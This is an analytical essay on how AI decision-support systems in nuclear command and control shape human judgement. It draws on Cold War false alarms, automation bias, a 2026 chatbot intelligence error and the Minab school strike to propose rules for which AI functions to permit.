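# Designing nuclear decision processes for the effects of AI decision support on human judgement

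## How nuclear decisions are made and what AI changes

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a state of nuclear attack, inform its leaders, and carry or withhold nuclear orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that the United States alone has more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems for this purpose. Computers have processed American warning data since the 1960s, but AI decision-support systems are newer. These systems filter, combine or interpret information, or recommend actions, while a human keeps the formal decision. They can change what officers and leaders believe about an attack well before anyone considers an order. People who design or review a nuclear decision process therefore have to plan for the software's effect on human judgement,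 which can be harmful even when the software is accurate.

The American process is the best documented, because false alarms in 1979 and 1980 prompted a Senate investigation and, decades later, the release of internal memos. Most of the public detail dates from 1980. Equipment and some names have changed since, and the government keeps much of the current procedure secret, but the order of the steps appears to be the same.

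### From launch to order

Missile warning begins with satellites that detect the infrared light of a burning rocket motor. Computers compare the satellite data with the signatures of earlier launches, and ground radars then search for the missile itself. Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe this sequence in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of their investigation for the Senate Armed Services Committee. A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites should detect it shortly after launch, and the northern radars several minutes later. A missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner, and coastal radars should detect it within minutes.

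Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensor types working on different physical principles must confirm an attack warning. A natural event that causes a false detection by one sensor will rarely cause one by the other. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and generated an attack report, but the Moon emits nothing that an infrared satellite would register as a rocket motor. Saltini and colleagues describe the rule as still in force in the United States, where an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. The drawback is that confirmation must wait for the slower sensor.

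In 1980 the warning data went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, assessed whether an attack was under way. Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska ran the bombers and land-based missiles, a job that now belongs to US Strategic Command. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland. Satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles fed all four posts directly. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and sent its results to the other posts. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two displays of a submarine missile attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD, and comparing them was the main way officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

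When the data suggested a threat, or were merely ambiguous, the posts conferred by conference call. These calls had three levels, each bringing in more senior people.

| Conference | Who takes part | How often, January 1979 to June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display conference | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, plus 147 on possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment conference | Adds senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
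| Missile attack conference | All senior personnel, including the president | None |

The first row is so large because the designers had to balance false alarms (warnings when there is no attack) against misses (attacks that produce no warning). Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem because satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also react to other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground. Even among the four threat assessment conferences, only one involved actual missile launches, a Soviet training exercise in March 1980 in which one missile's projected path looked unusual.

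NORAD's commander ended a missile display conference by judging whether a threat existed. A threat assessment conference also directed the first steps to keep forces from being destroyed on the ground, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. SAC's duty controller could send bomber crews to their aircraft without waiting for a conference. Some military action was therefore meant to begin before the assessment was finished, because aircraft would have only minutes to escape.

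If the threat persisted, the missile attack conference would bring in the president, who would hear the assessment and the available options. Only the president has the authority to order nuclear use. Officers then authenticate the order and send it to the forces as a coded emergency action message. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, who put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes.

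Those minutes are so few because of the option of launch under attack, which means launching nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike but before the strike destroys them. A leader prepared to absorb the strike and retaliate with whatever survives could wait for detonations, which could not be confused with a sensor fault for long. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that once the option entered American war plans in the late 1970s, it weakened older safeguards, including confirmation that an attack was really in progress.

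Other states have built different processes, though Russia, like the United States, has a large Cold War system under a single decision-maker. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for use if a first strike killed the leadership. Given signs such as nuclear detonations and lost contact with the leaders, a few officers in a bunker could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders. According to Saltini and colleagues, China has a much simpler system with no Cold War hardware to retrofit, so it can adopt new technology faster. China long kept most warheads apart from their missiles, but according to American assessments it is now building the satellites and radars needed to respond to an attack before it lands. Britain and France rely mainly on submarines that an attacker cannot easily find, so neither has much reason to launch before an incoming strike lands.

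### Four false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, with over 200 submarine-launched missiles incoming. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses how convincing the picture was. It was convincing because it came from software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation had somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers reported that a staffer had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later conceded that the exact failure could not be replicated.

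Officials at SAC and the Pentagon had found grounds for doubt within sixty seconds. Defense Secretary Harold Brown listed them in a report to President Carter, which Odom passed up through the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Satellites showed no launches and radars showed no submarine missiles, and both systems were working normally. Brown reported that a threat assessment conference declared the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without him aboard, were taking off or already in the air.

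Popular accounts of that morning claim more than the documents support. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had an interest in reassuring his president, but he was also writing within days of the event. The famous 3 a.m. telephone call, in which national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told that 2,200 missiles were coming, is also hard to reconcile with that date. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* places the start of the alarm shortly before 9 a.m. at Cheyenne Mountain, which is late morning in Washington. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, instead links the call to the following June, when an alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

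That alarm, on 3 June 1980, looked much less like a war. SAC's display showed two submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. It cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Some minutes later, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. According to Hart and Goldwater's interviews with Air Force personnel, every command post dismissed the data within minutes for three reasons: no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no logical pattern of attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

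The cause was a faulty chip, worth less than fifty cents, in the equipment that packaged NORAD's results for transmission. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the missile counts would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

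The incident continued after the data were dismissed. About two minutes in, SAC had sent its bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's duty officer later called a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a result. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the conference was "a way of terminating the incident". Podvig finds their judgement far too generous, since NORAD had already reported more than once that nothing was coming. In Podvig's reconstruction, the conference closed 32 minutes after the first false reading.

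The fault came back on 6 June while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find it. This time the conference ended within four minutes. The command posts already knew that the equipment was producing false data, but SAC again sent its crews to their engines and took 17 minutes to stand down.

Most of the remedies gave people another way to check the data. NORAD got a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the test message. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, a special secure telephone connection would link NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon until the review of the system was complete, so that staff could override a false display by voice. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds. *3/6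 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, records a similar change, under which SAC would wait for a NORAD statement of confidence or for direct sensor data before raising its posture.

The third case is a Soviet false alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported to a bunker south of Moscow that one American missile had been launched, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traces the alarm to sunlight, probably reflecting off high clouds above a missile field in Montana when the sun, the field and the satellite lined up. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, judged the alarm false because he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and because he distrusted the satellites. His distrust was informed. He was a software engineer who, according to Russia Matters'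 *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), spent most working days adjusting the warning system's algorithms, and the system had entered service before it was fully ready.

Physics Today adds that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing. But according to Forden and colleagues, the radars could give at most 15 minutes of warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. For about a quarter of an hour, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not there was an attack, and Petrov had to judge before radar could help settle the matter. No precise public timeline of the night exists to compare with the American ones.

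Petrov had no authority to launch nuclear weapons, contrary to the popular story that he saved the world by declining to. His bunker validated satellite warnings for the next command post up, and several layers of command stood between it and any launch decision. Forden and colleagues think the alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled officers there telephoning for more information. Soviet plans also called for waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so a satellite warning could at most have triggered a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate. Petrov's call is still just as creditable. He could not know how his superiors would react, he contradicted a computer assessment in which the system's designers took pride, and he later felt that investigators were looking for a scapegoat.

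Petrov reasoned that the warning showed too few missiles to be a real attack. This worked because the false signal happened to be small. By the same test, the simulated attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 would easily have passed as real.

In the fourth case nothing malfunctioned. On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a large rocket rising off Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and the track resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the mobile terminal of the nuclear command system. By most accounts, the rocket's course away from Russia showed within minutes that it was not an attack. PBS also reports that early-warning satellites generally help reassure American and Russian leaders during such alarms,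 because they can show that the other side's missile fields are quiet. The public record does not show which Russian officers doubted the warning or exactly when, and historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

### The belief behind the order

Hart and Goldwater concluded from the June 1980 false alarms that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", since people had corrected the machine's error before anything irrevocable happened. Brown had been similarly reassured by the 1979 false alarm. The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed, arguing that the same crews might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. Podvig objects that the people involved gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see that the sensors showed no attack.

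The failing Podvig has in mind is called automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on its errors or by missing what it does not flag. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Both definitions depend on the machine's accuracy, so nobody can diagnose either failing from behaviour alone. Petrov's distrust of the satellites was sound given how new and faulty they were, but the same distrust of a good system during a real attack would have been a disaster.

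It is also not obvious that SAC's crews started their engines out of automation bias. A threshold for action is the strength of belief or evidence at which a person or organisation takes a given step, and SAC's threshold for starting engines was very low. The step was reversible, and waiting could have meant losing the bombers, so Hart and Goldwater called it prudent. That defence is reasonable for 3 June but much weaker for 6 June, when the command posts knew about the fault and SAC's procedure took no account of it.

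In all these cases people judged the alarm to be false using evidence that had not come through the component that raised it: direct sensor feeds in 1979 and 1980, knowledge of American strategy and of the satellites' defects in 1983, and the rocket's continuing track in 1995. AI decision support could strengthen this kind of check or remove it. Podvig asks what would have happened in June 1980 if the officers had been looking at a situation assessment from a sophisticated algorithm. A call to NORAD might not have helped if NORAD's staff did not know how the software had produced the assessment. The errors of 1980 were also easy to spot because they were incoherent. Software that reconciles conflicting inputs into one plausible picture could remove the inconsistencies that made the duty officers suspicious. If the officers also saw the direct feeds only through that software, they would have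 nothing left to compare its picture with.

American officials usually respond to worries about AI by promising that a human will make the final decision. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force assured an audience that the president will always decide whether to use the weapon. Other nuclear states have made similar commitments. Even if they all keep them, a president who decides in a few minutes will still act on a belief that an attack of a particular size is under way from a particular country. If software selected the evidence, merged it and attached a confidence figure, it did much to form that belief, and a rule about who gives the order does not address that influence.

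Major General Ty Neuman, on the same panel as Gebara, said a human should stay in the loop because data can be corrupted. This is a good reason, but a human can catch corrupted data only if they have other information to check it against.

### AI in warning systems in 2025 and 2026

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, notes that rule-based systems, which apply instructions written by people, have been part of nuclear command since the Cold War. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system now includes algorithms that merge sensor data and characterise threats, automatic reporting on the readiness of nuclear forces, software that presents options to leaders, and programs that compose the emergency action message once a human has decided. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*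 (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, also reports that rule-based AI is used in early warning. It says the United States is probably exploring machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, and leaves open whether the government is considering generative models of the kind behind chatbots.

Participants at that workshop ranked early warning among the lower-stakes uses because the software there only combines data streams. The false alarms give some reason to doubt this ranking. The chip that failed in 1980 only helped to format messages, an even simpler task than combining data.

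A second group of systems is under development, by contractors or by the military itself. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Writing in November 2026, Agahi still treated this benefit as conditional on the software's success. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that the military was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools for leaders in complex, time-sensitive situations. He later indicated that the aim was for the command to answer a president who asks how to carry out a decision with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

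Agreements between AI companies and the government are weaker evidence of AI's integration into nuclear command than they may appear. OpenAI has a partnership with the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, and Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate what its models can do in the nuclear domain. Saltini and colleagues take these as signs that the integration of advanced AI into nuclear command is very probably under way. But the laboratories design and maintain weapons and do not run the warning system. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop heard that much of the American system is too old to support modern AI in operations at all. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports partnerships between Northrop Grumman and Camgian and between BAE and Scale AI, but these concern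 missile defence.

The most specific public document is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Responses are due by 24 September 2026. The office wants AI software, which does not yet exist, to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The software should attribute events to particular actors and find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". New data should reach the display within five seconds, and ideally within two.

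Some of the requirements would help a sceptical duty officer. Outputs must come with transparent reasoning, a confidence score and provenance, which is a record of the sources and processing steps that produced a claim. Companies must also document their algorithms, models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. Other requirements allow for processes that do not involve the officer. The alerts must support workflows in which an analyst takes part, workflows that a human only supervises, and fully automated workflows. A second output must go directly from machine to machine to drive command-and-control processes.

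The call concerns space and missile threats in general, and its project description does not mention nuclear command. The work may still affect nuclear command in practice, since most American NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions. A successful prototype could also move into production quickly, because the terms allow a follow-on contract without further competition that several organisations within the department could use. As of mid-2025, the Federation of American Scientists knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for deciding where in nuclear command such a tool may be used.

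## Tracing where AI shapes the evidence and deciding what it may do

A designer has to find AI's influence on a nuclear decision before limiting it. Listing the NC3 systems that contain AI would miss much of that influence. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that conventional sensors, intelligence systems and chatbots outside NC3 also shape nuclear judgements, sometimes without the decision-makers knowing that AI is involved. Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought AI into the analysis of drone video. He wants governments to map these influences now and show the results to senior leaders, because in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

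Tracing works better when it starts from the leader and goes backwards. The designer takes a statement that a president might hear in a missile attack conference, such as "200 missiles launched from submarines, high confidence", and asks what produced it. The designer then asks the same about each input, until every branch ends at a sensor, a human source or a stored record. Wherever software selected, merged, labelled or worded something, the designer records what people later in the chain can no longer see, how an error would become visible, and whether anyone could check it in time. The time available depends on the crisis. Shanahan notes that leaders may have minutes after a launch warning but days or weeks in other situations, and the same tool may serve in both.

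### The map, function by function

| What the AI does | What people no longer see | How an error would show | Whether anyone can check in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discards sensor noise | The discarded detections | Another sensor picks up what the filter removed | Only if the second sensor reports soon enough |
| Fuses sources | Disagreements between the sources | The fused picture conflicts with a direct feed | Within minutes if people still have direct feeds |
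| Identifies objects | Other things the object could be | The object behaves unexpectedly, or someone re-examines the data | Sometimes for missiles, usually for ships and buildings |
| Infers intent | The conduct behind the inference, and innocent explanations for it | Possibly never | Other analysts can dispute it but rarely refute it |
| Summarises intelligence | Caveats, weak sourcing, omitted reports | Someone opens the originals | In hours or days, hardly in minutes |
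| Generates options | The options it left out | A planner notices a gap or an unworkable option | Before a crisis, but hardly during one |
| Recommends an option | The trade-offs behind the ranking | Mostly after the leader has acted | Only if an independent assessment already exists |

The noise filter is probably the easiest function to approve and the hardest to supervise. Officers will notice if a filter lets through too many false alarms, because they have to confer about them, but they get no such feedback about what it removes. A filter that discards faint or odd infrared detections will have an excellent peacetime record, since almost every odd detection in peacetime is noise. Designers can store the discarded detections, have analysts review a sample of them, and run recordings of real missile tests through the filter. If the filter removed a launch during an attack, these checks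 would not help, and officers would learn of the launch only when radar found the missile.

How an AI that fuses early-warning data handles a false alarm depends partly on where it gets each feed. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have read the false alarm of November 1979 as genuine, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack. Software that read only the corrupted stream feeding the displays would have made this mistake, as Lin expects. If it had also read the sensors directly, its inputs would have contradicted each other, because the sensors were reporting nothing. Whether it then reported or masked the contradiction would depend on its design.

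Assessments of an adversary's intent are harder to check than predictions of a missile's track. Evaluators can compare a predicted track with the place where the missile came down, but they may never learn what an adversary intended. If software classifies an adversary as preparing to strike and no strike comes, the adversary may have changed its mind or may never have planned one. Even after years of use, developers could have almost no assessments of intent that they can reliably score as right or wrong.

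A summary of intelligence loses information even when every sentence in it is true. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says bad intelligence officers have always briefed without explaining where their data came from (quoted in Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sourcing. The designer should therefore check whether a reader can trace a sentence in the summary back to the original report, and how long that takes.

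Software that generates options without recommending one can still influence the decision, because a president with only a few minutes will choose from the options presented. If the software leaves out waiting for more evidence, or describes it in less detail than the strikes, it has influenced the choice without ranking anything. Lin imagines an extreme case in which no human appears between the sensors and a high-confidence recommendation to the leader. Even that arrangement would technically keep a human in the loop, since the leader would still make the decision.

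The map should also include how an adversary might interpret the AI's actions. Lin imagines an AI with authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. The AI has no connection to nuclear command, but if the satellites also serve the other side's nuclear forces, its leaders could see the attack as a strategic threat. A reviewer should therefore ask what automated conventional operations would look like on an adversary's warning screens. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) put more weight on such indirect effects than he had in his article a year earlier. He said the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions, shapes what commanders believe and increasingly takes actions itself.

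### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year, during the war with Iran. The account relies entirely on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment (Schuler, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, 2026). Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately respond (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

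According to the sources, a Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

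The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) calls the error a hallucination, meaning something a language model made up. That may be right, but the public details leave open that the chatbot misread the manifest or drew too strong a conclusion from ambiguous intercepts. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and Keating notes that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. The type of error matters for prevention because a rule that every claim must link to a source would expose an invented fact fairly quickly but would do less against an excessive inference, which can cite genuine sources.

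On the map, AI shaped this evidence at least three times: it fused sources, identified the cargo and worded the report. A reviewer would be most likely to approve the wording without scrutiny, since reformatting text seems clerical. But people in an organisation take a familiar format as a sign that an analyst has done the usual work. According to Schuler, the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A map that recorded only the analytical uses of AI would have missed the step that made the error credible.

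Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer, better than the commanders, who may not have known that AI was involved. According to The Maritime Executive, officials realised that AI had produced the report's contents only when they re-examined it. Training commanders to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them, because the report looked like any other.

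Disclosure might have helped. Shanahan had proposed a year earlier that leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support the development of nuclear options. Read literally, this would not have covered the ship report, which supported a boarding rather than a nuclear option. But a false belief that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons components could easily affect a later judgement about China's intentions, and Shanahan warns that the output of non-nuclear work can enter nuclear planning without attribution. Labelling would therefore have to start with ordinary intelligence reports, and the label would have to stay attached when someone quotes or summarises them.

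The officials could check again because a boarding takes time to prepare and they had the originals, but they still caught the error late. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying targets. A missile warning would leave no time to re-examine the intelligence behind it. This case is more like the slow part of a nuclear crisis, when such reports build up and determine what leaders believe by the time a warning arrives.

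### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an attack destroyed an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ somewhat. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg reporting, says the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, when O'Connor reviewed the case in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

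Anonymous officials and press reports attribute the error to out-of-date targeting data. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a probable intelligence error on the target list. The Yeshiva World reports that military databases still identified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database.

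The role of AI is much less certain. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes it as a data-fusion and decision-support program that identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits it with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. O'Connor mentions reports that blame over-reliance on AI, among other causes, for the school strike, but the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reject that explanation. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude suggested about 1,000 targets that day, but Defense One (2026) argues that Claude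 appears to be an add-on, since Maven's data-fusion functions are older than any large language model. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, the software may or may not have influenced that person.

A stale record could have led to this strike without any AI, because planners searching the same database by hand would have found the same site listed as a military facility. According to Semafor, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the record.

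AI may have made a careful review less likely by increasing the pace. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, says operators have extremely short windows in which to review targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not prove that the review of the school was rushed. The school was a fixed site, so planners could have rechecked it in the weeks or years before the war, whatever the pace on the first day. The public evidence does not show how long anyone spent on this target, or when.

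The lesson of Minab is that when a branch of the map ends in a stored record, the designer needs to know when someone last verified the record, who is responsible for it, and how a correction made elsewhere would reach it. If The Decoder's account is right, the system needed one more connection between two databases, and more capable AI downstream would have made little difference without that connection.

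After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for updating information on planned targets before a strike. These changes address the reported cause. The additional sources matter most, because software that rechecks a record against the database it came from will find no discrepancy, even if the record is wrong.

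Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, and Pentagon officials stress that it neither selects nor removes targets on its own. An alert about an old record therefore helps only if someone is responsible for resolving it and correcting the entry. Alerts also create a new risk, because busy analysts may come to treat the absence of one as clearance. A later section covers experiments on over-reliance that bear on how likely this is. No public figures show how many bad records the new functions catch or miss. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Such checks are at least possible in conventional war, but a nuclear process has to find its outdated records in peacetime.

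### Which functions to permit

Governments have promised to keep humans in control, but their wording does not settle which of the seven functions AI may perform. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover assessing warning data, if someone first decides that a given tool is critical. The 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi concerned only the decision to use the weapons. Lin concludes that the scope of "the loop" remains unclear for early warning and targeting recommendations.

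Lin proposes six conditions that make an application of AI less risky:

- mistakes have minor consequences
- commercial companies are pursuing something similar
- people have enough time to review the output
- evaluators can compare the output with a clear ground truth
- the rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails
- independent safeguards can limit the worst results of a failure

Predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail, meets most or all of these. Recommending a nuclear option under attack meets almost none. Fusing warning data falls in between. It can be separable if the direct feeds remain, and evaluators can test parts of it, but the stakes are very high and time is short.

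Lin says the conditions have no common measure and advises policymakers to look at how many of them hold. But in a count, several minor advantages could outweigh one disqualifying defect. A tool that is separable, testable and similar to a commercial product would satisfy half the list even if an error could start a war within minutes. It would be safer to rule out any use that combines high stakes with no time for review, and to use the other conditions to choose among the rest.

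Having time to review AI recommendations reduces risk only when a procedure requires someone to use that time and that person has current information. Lin considers preplanned target selection safer than real-time selection because people can evaluate the recommendations carefully, but the school in Minab was apparently a fixed entry that reviewers could have examined for years.

Shanahan is concerned that tolerable errors in many connected systems could combine into an intolerable one, so a tool that passes review alone might still be dangerous when used alongside others. He is less interested in sorting functions one by one. He would allow AI in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research, and would consider prohibitions wherever studies find that the cumulative effects are too harmful. In September 2025 he judged language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence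 analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since, which weakens his objection to their brittleness more than his objection to their opacity.

Alice Saltini called in 2023 for a moratorium on integrating AI into nuclear decision-making. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), she and Yanliang Pan took a different approach, borrowed from the safety regulation of civil nuclear power. Governments would set a ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch and require the whole system to stay under it, whatever technology it used. This addresses Shanahan's worry about combinations better than any list of permitted functions. But a credible estimate would need the probability that tired officers, a novel model and an ambiguous signal combine to cause a failure, and nobody has data on that.

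Paul Scharre and Michael Depp are more hopeful in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024). They argue that AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning and detection and by making retaliatory forces more resilient, provided that designers combine machine speed with human flexibility and guard against automation bias. This is a useful corrective to the cautious positions, because excluding AI also has drawbacks. Better detection could clear up a false alarm sooner, and Lin also accepts that AI might help resolve conflicting signals faster. The disagreement is mostly about whether designers can improve detection without creating misplaced confidence.

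*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner, Burtell and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives commanders a framework built around a system's scope, its data and how people interact with it. Scope matters most here. Permission to use AI "in early warning" is too broad to test. A reviewer needs a specific task, such as "estimates whether a rising infrared source is a ballistic missile, from these satellites, in these conditions", and needs to know who will notice when the tool is working outside those limits. A general-purpose chatbot is difficult to approve this way because users can ask it anything. Probably no one had evaluated the chatbot in the ship incident for identifying cargo from manifests and intercepts.

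The risk also depends on a state's nuclear posture. Lin points out that errors in warning software are less dangerous in a state with no silo-based missiles to lose. Britain, which has none, could reasonably permit a fusion tool that the United States should restrict, even if the software were identical.

### Whether detection is safer than intent

The usual rule of thumb is that AI may help detect objects but should not be used to infer intentions. Lin directly supports the restriction on inferring intentions, calling tasks such as determining intent inherently risky and less suited to AI. The argument for allowing detection is that evaluators can test a detector against real missile tests and space launches, which happen every year, and can establish whether a missile was in the air. No comparable record exists of nuclear attacks and the intentions that preceded them.

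But errors in a function that is easy to test beforehand can still be hard to correct in use. A detection error affects every later function. It comes when officers have the least time, and they tend to take it as fact. By contrast, people usually recognise a judgement about intent as an opinion, and in a slow crisis they can debate it for days.

Both of the 2026 cases also involved a mistake in identification, one about a ship's cargo and the other about what a building was. They show that people can make a serious mistake even on a question with a definite factual answer if nobody looks the answer up. Two widely reported cases are not enough to show that identification fails more often than judgements of intent, especially as a wrong judgement of intent may never come to light.

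The boundary between detecting an event and judging its intent is also hard to hold in practice. In 1995, Russian radars detected a real rocket and the mistake was about its purpose, while Petrov rejected a false detection partly by reasoning about intent. If software reports "attack" rather than "five rising infrared sources over Montana", its output includes a judgement about intent as well as a detection, but a procurement document may still describe it as a detection system.

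The false alarms suggest that a better test for permitting an AI function is whether a person can challenge its output in the time available, using information that the same software has not processed. Noise filtering and tracking can pass if the raw data remains available, a second type of sensor covers the same events, and analysts audit what the software discards. Fusion can pass if operators can also see the direct feeds and a display shows where they disagree. Identification tools should describe physical features and list alternative explanations, but people should decide whether to use words like "attack".

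AI summaries are acceptable in slow crises if every claim links to its source and the summary stays labelled as AI-generated. They are much harder to justify as the only thing a leader reads in the final minutes. Planners can use AI to draft options in peacetime, when they have time to find what is missing, but options that software drafts during an attack would reach the president almost unchecked.

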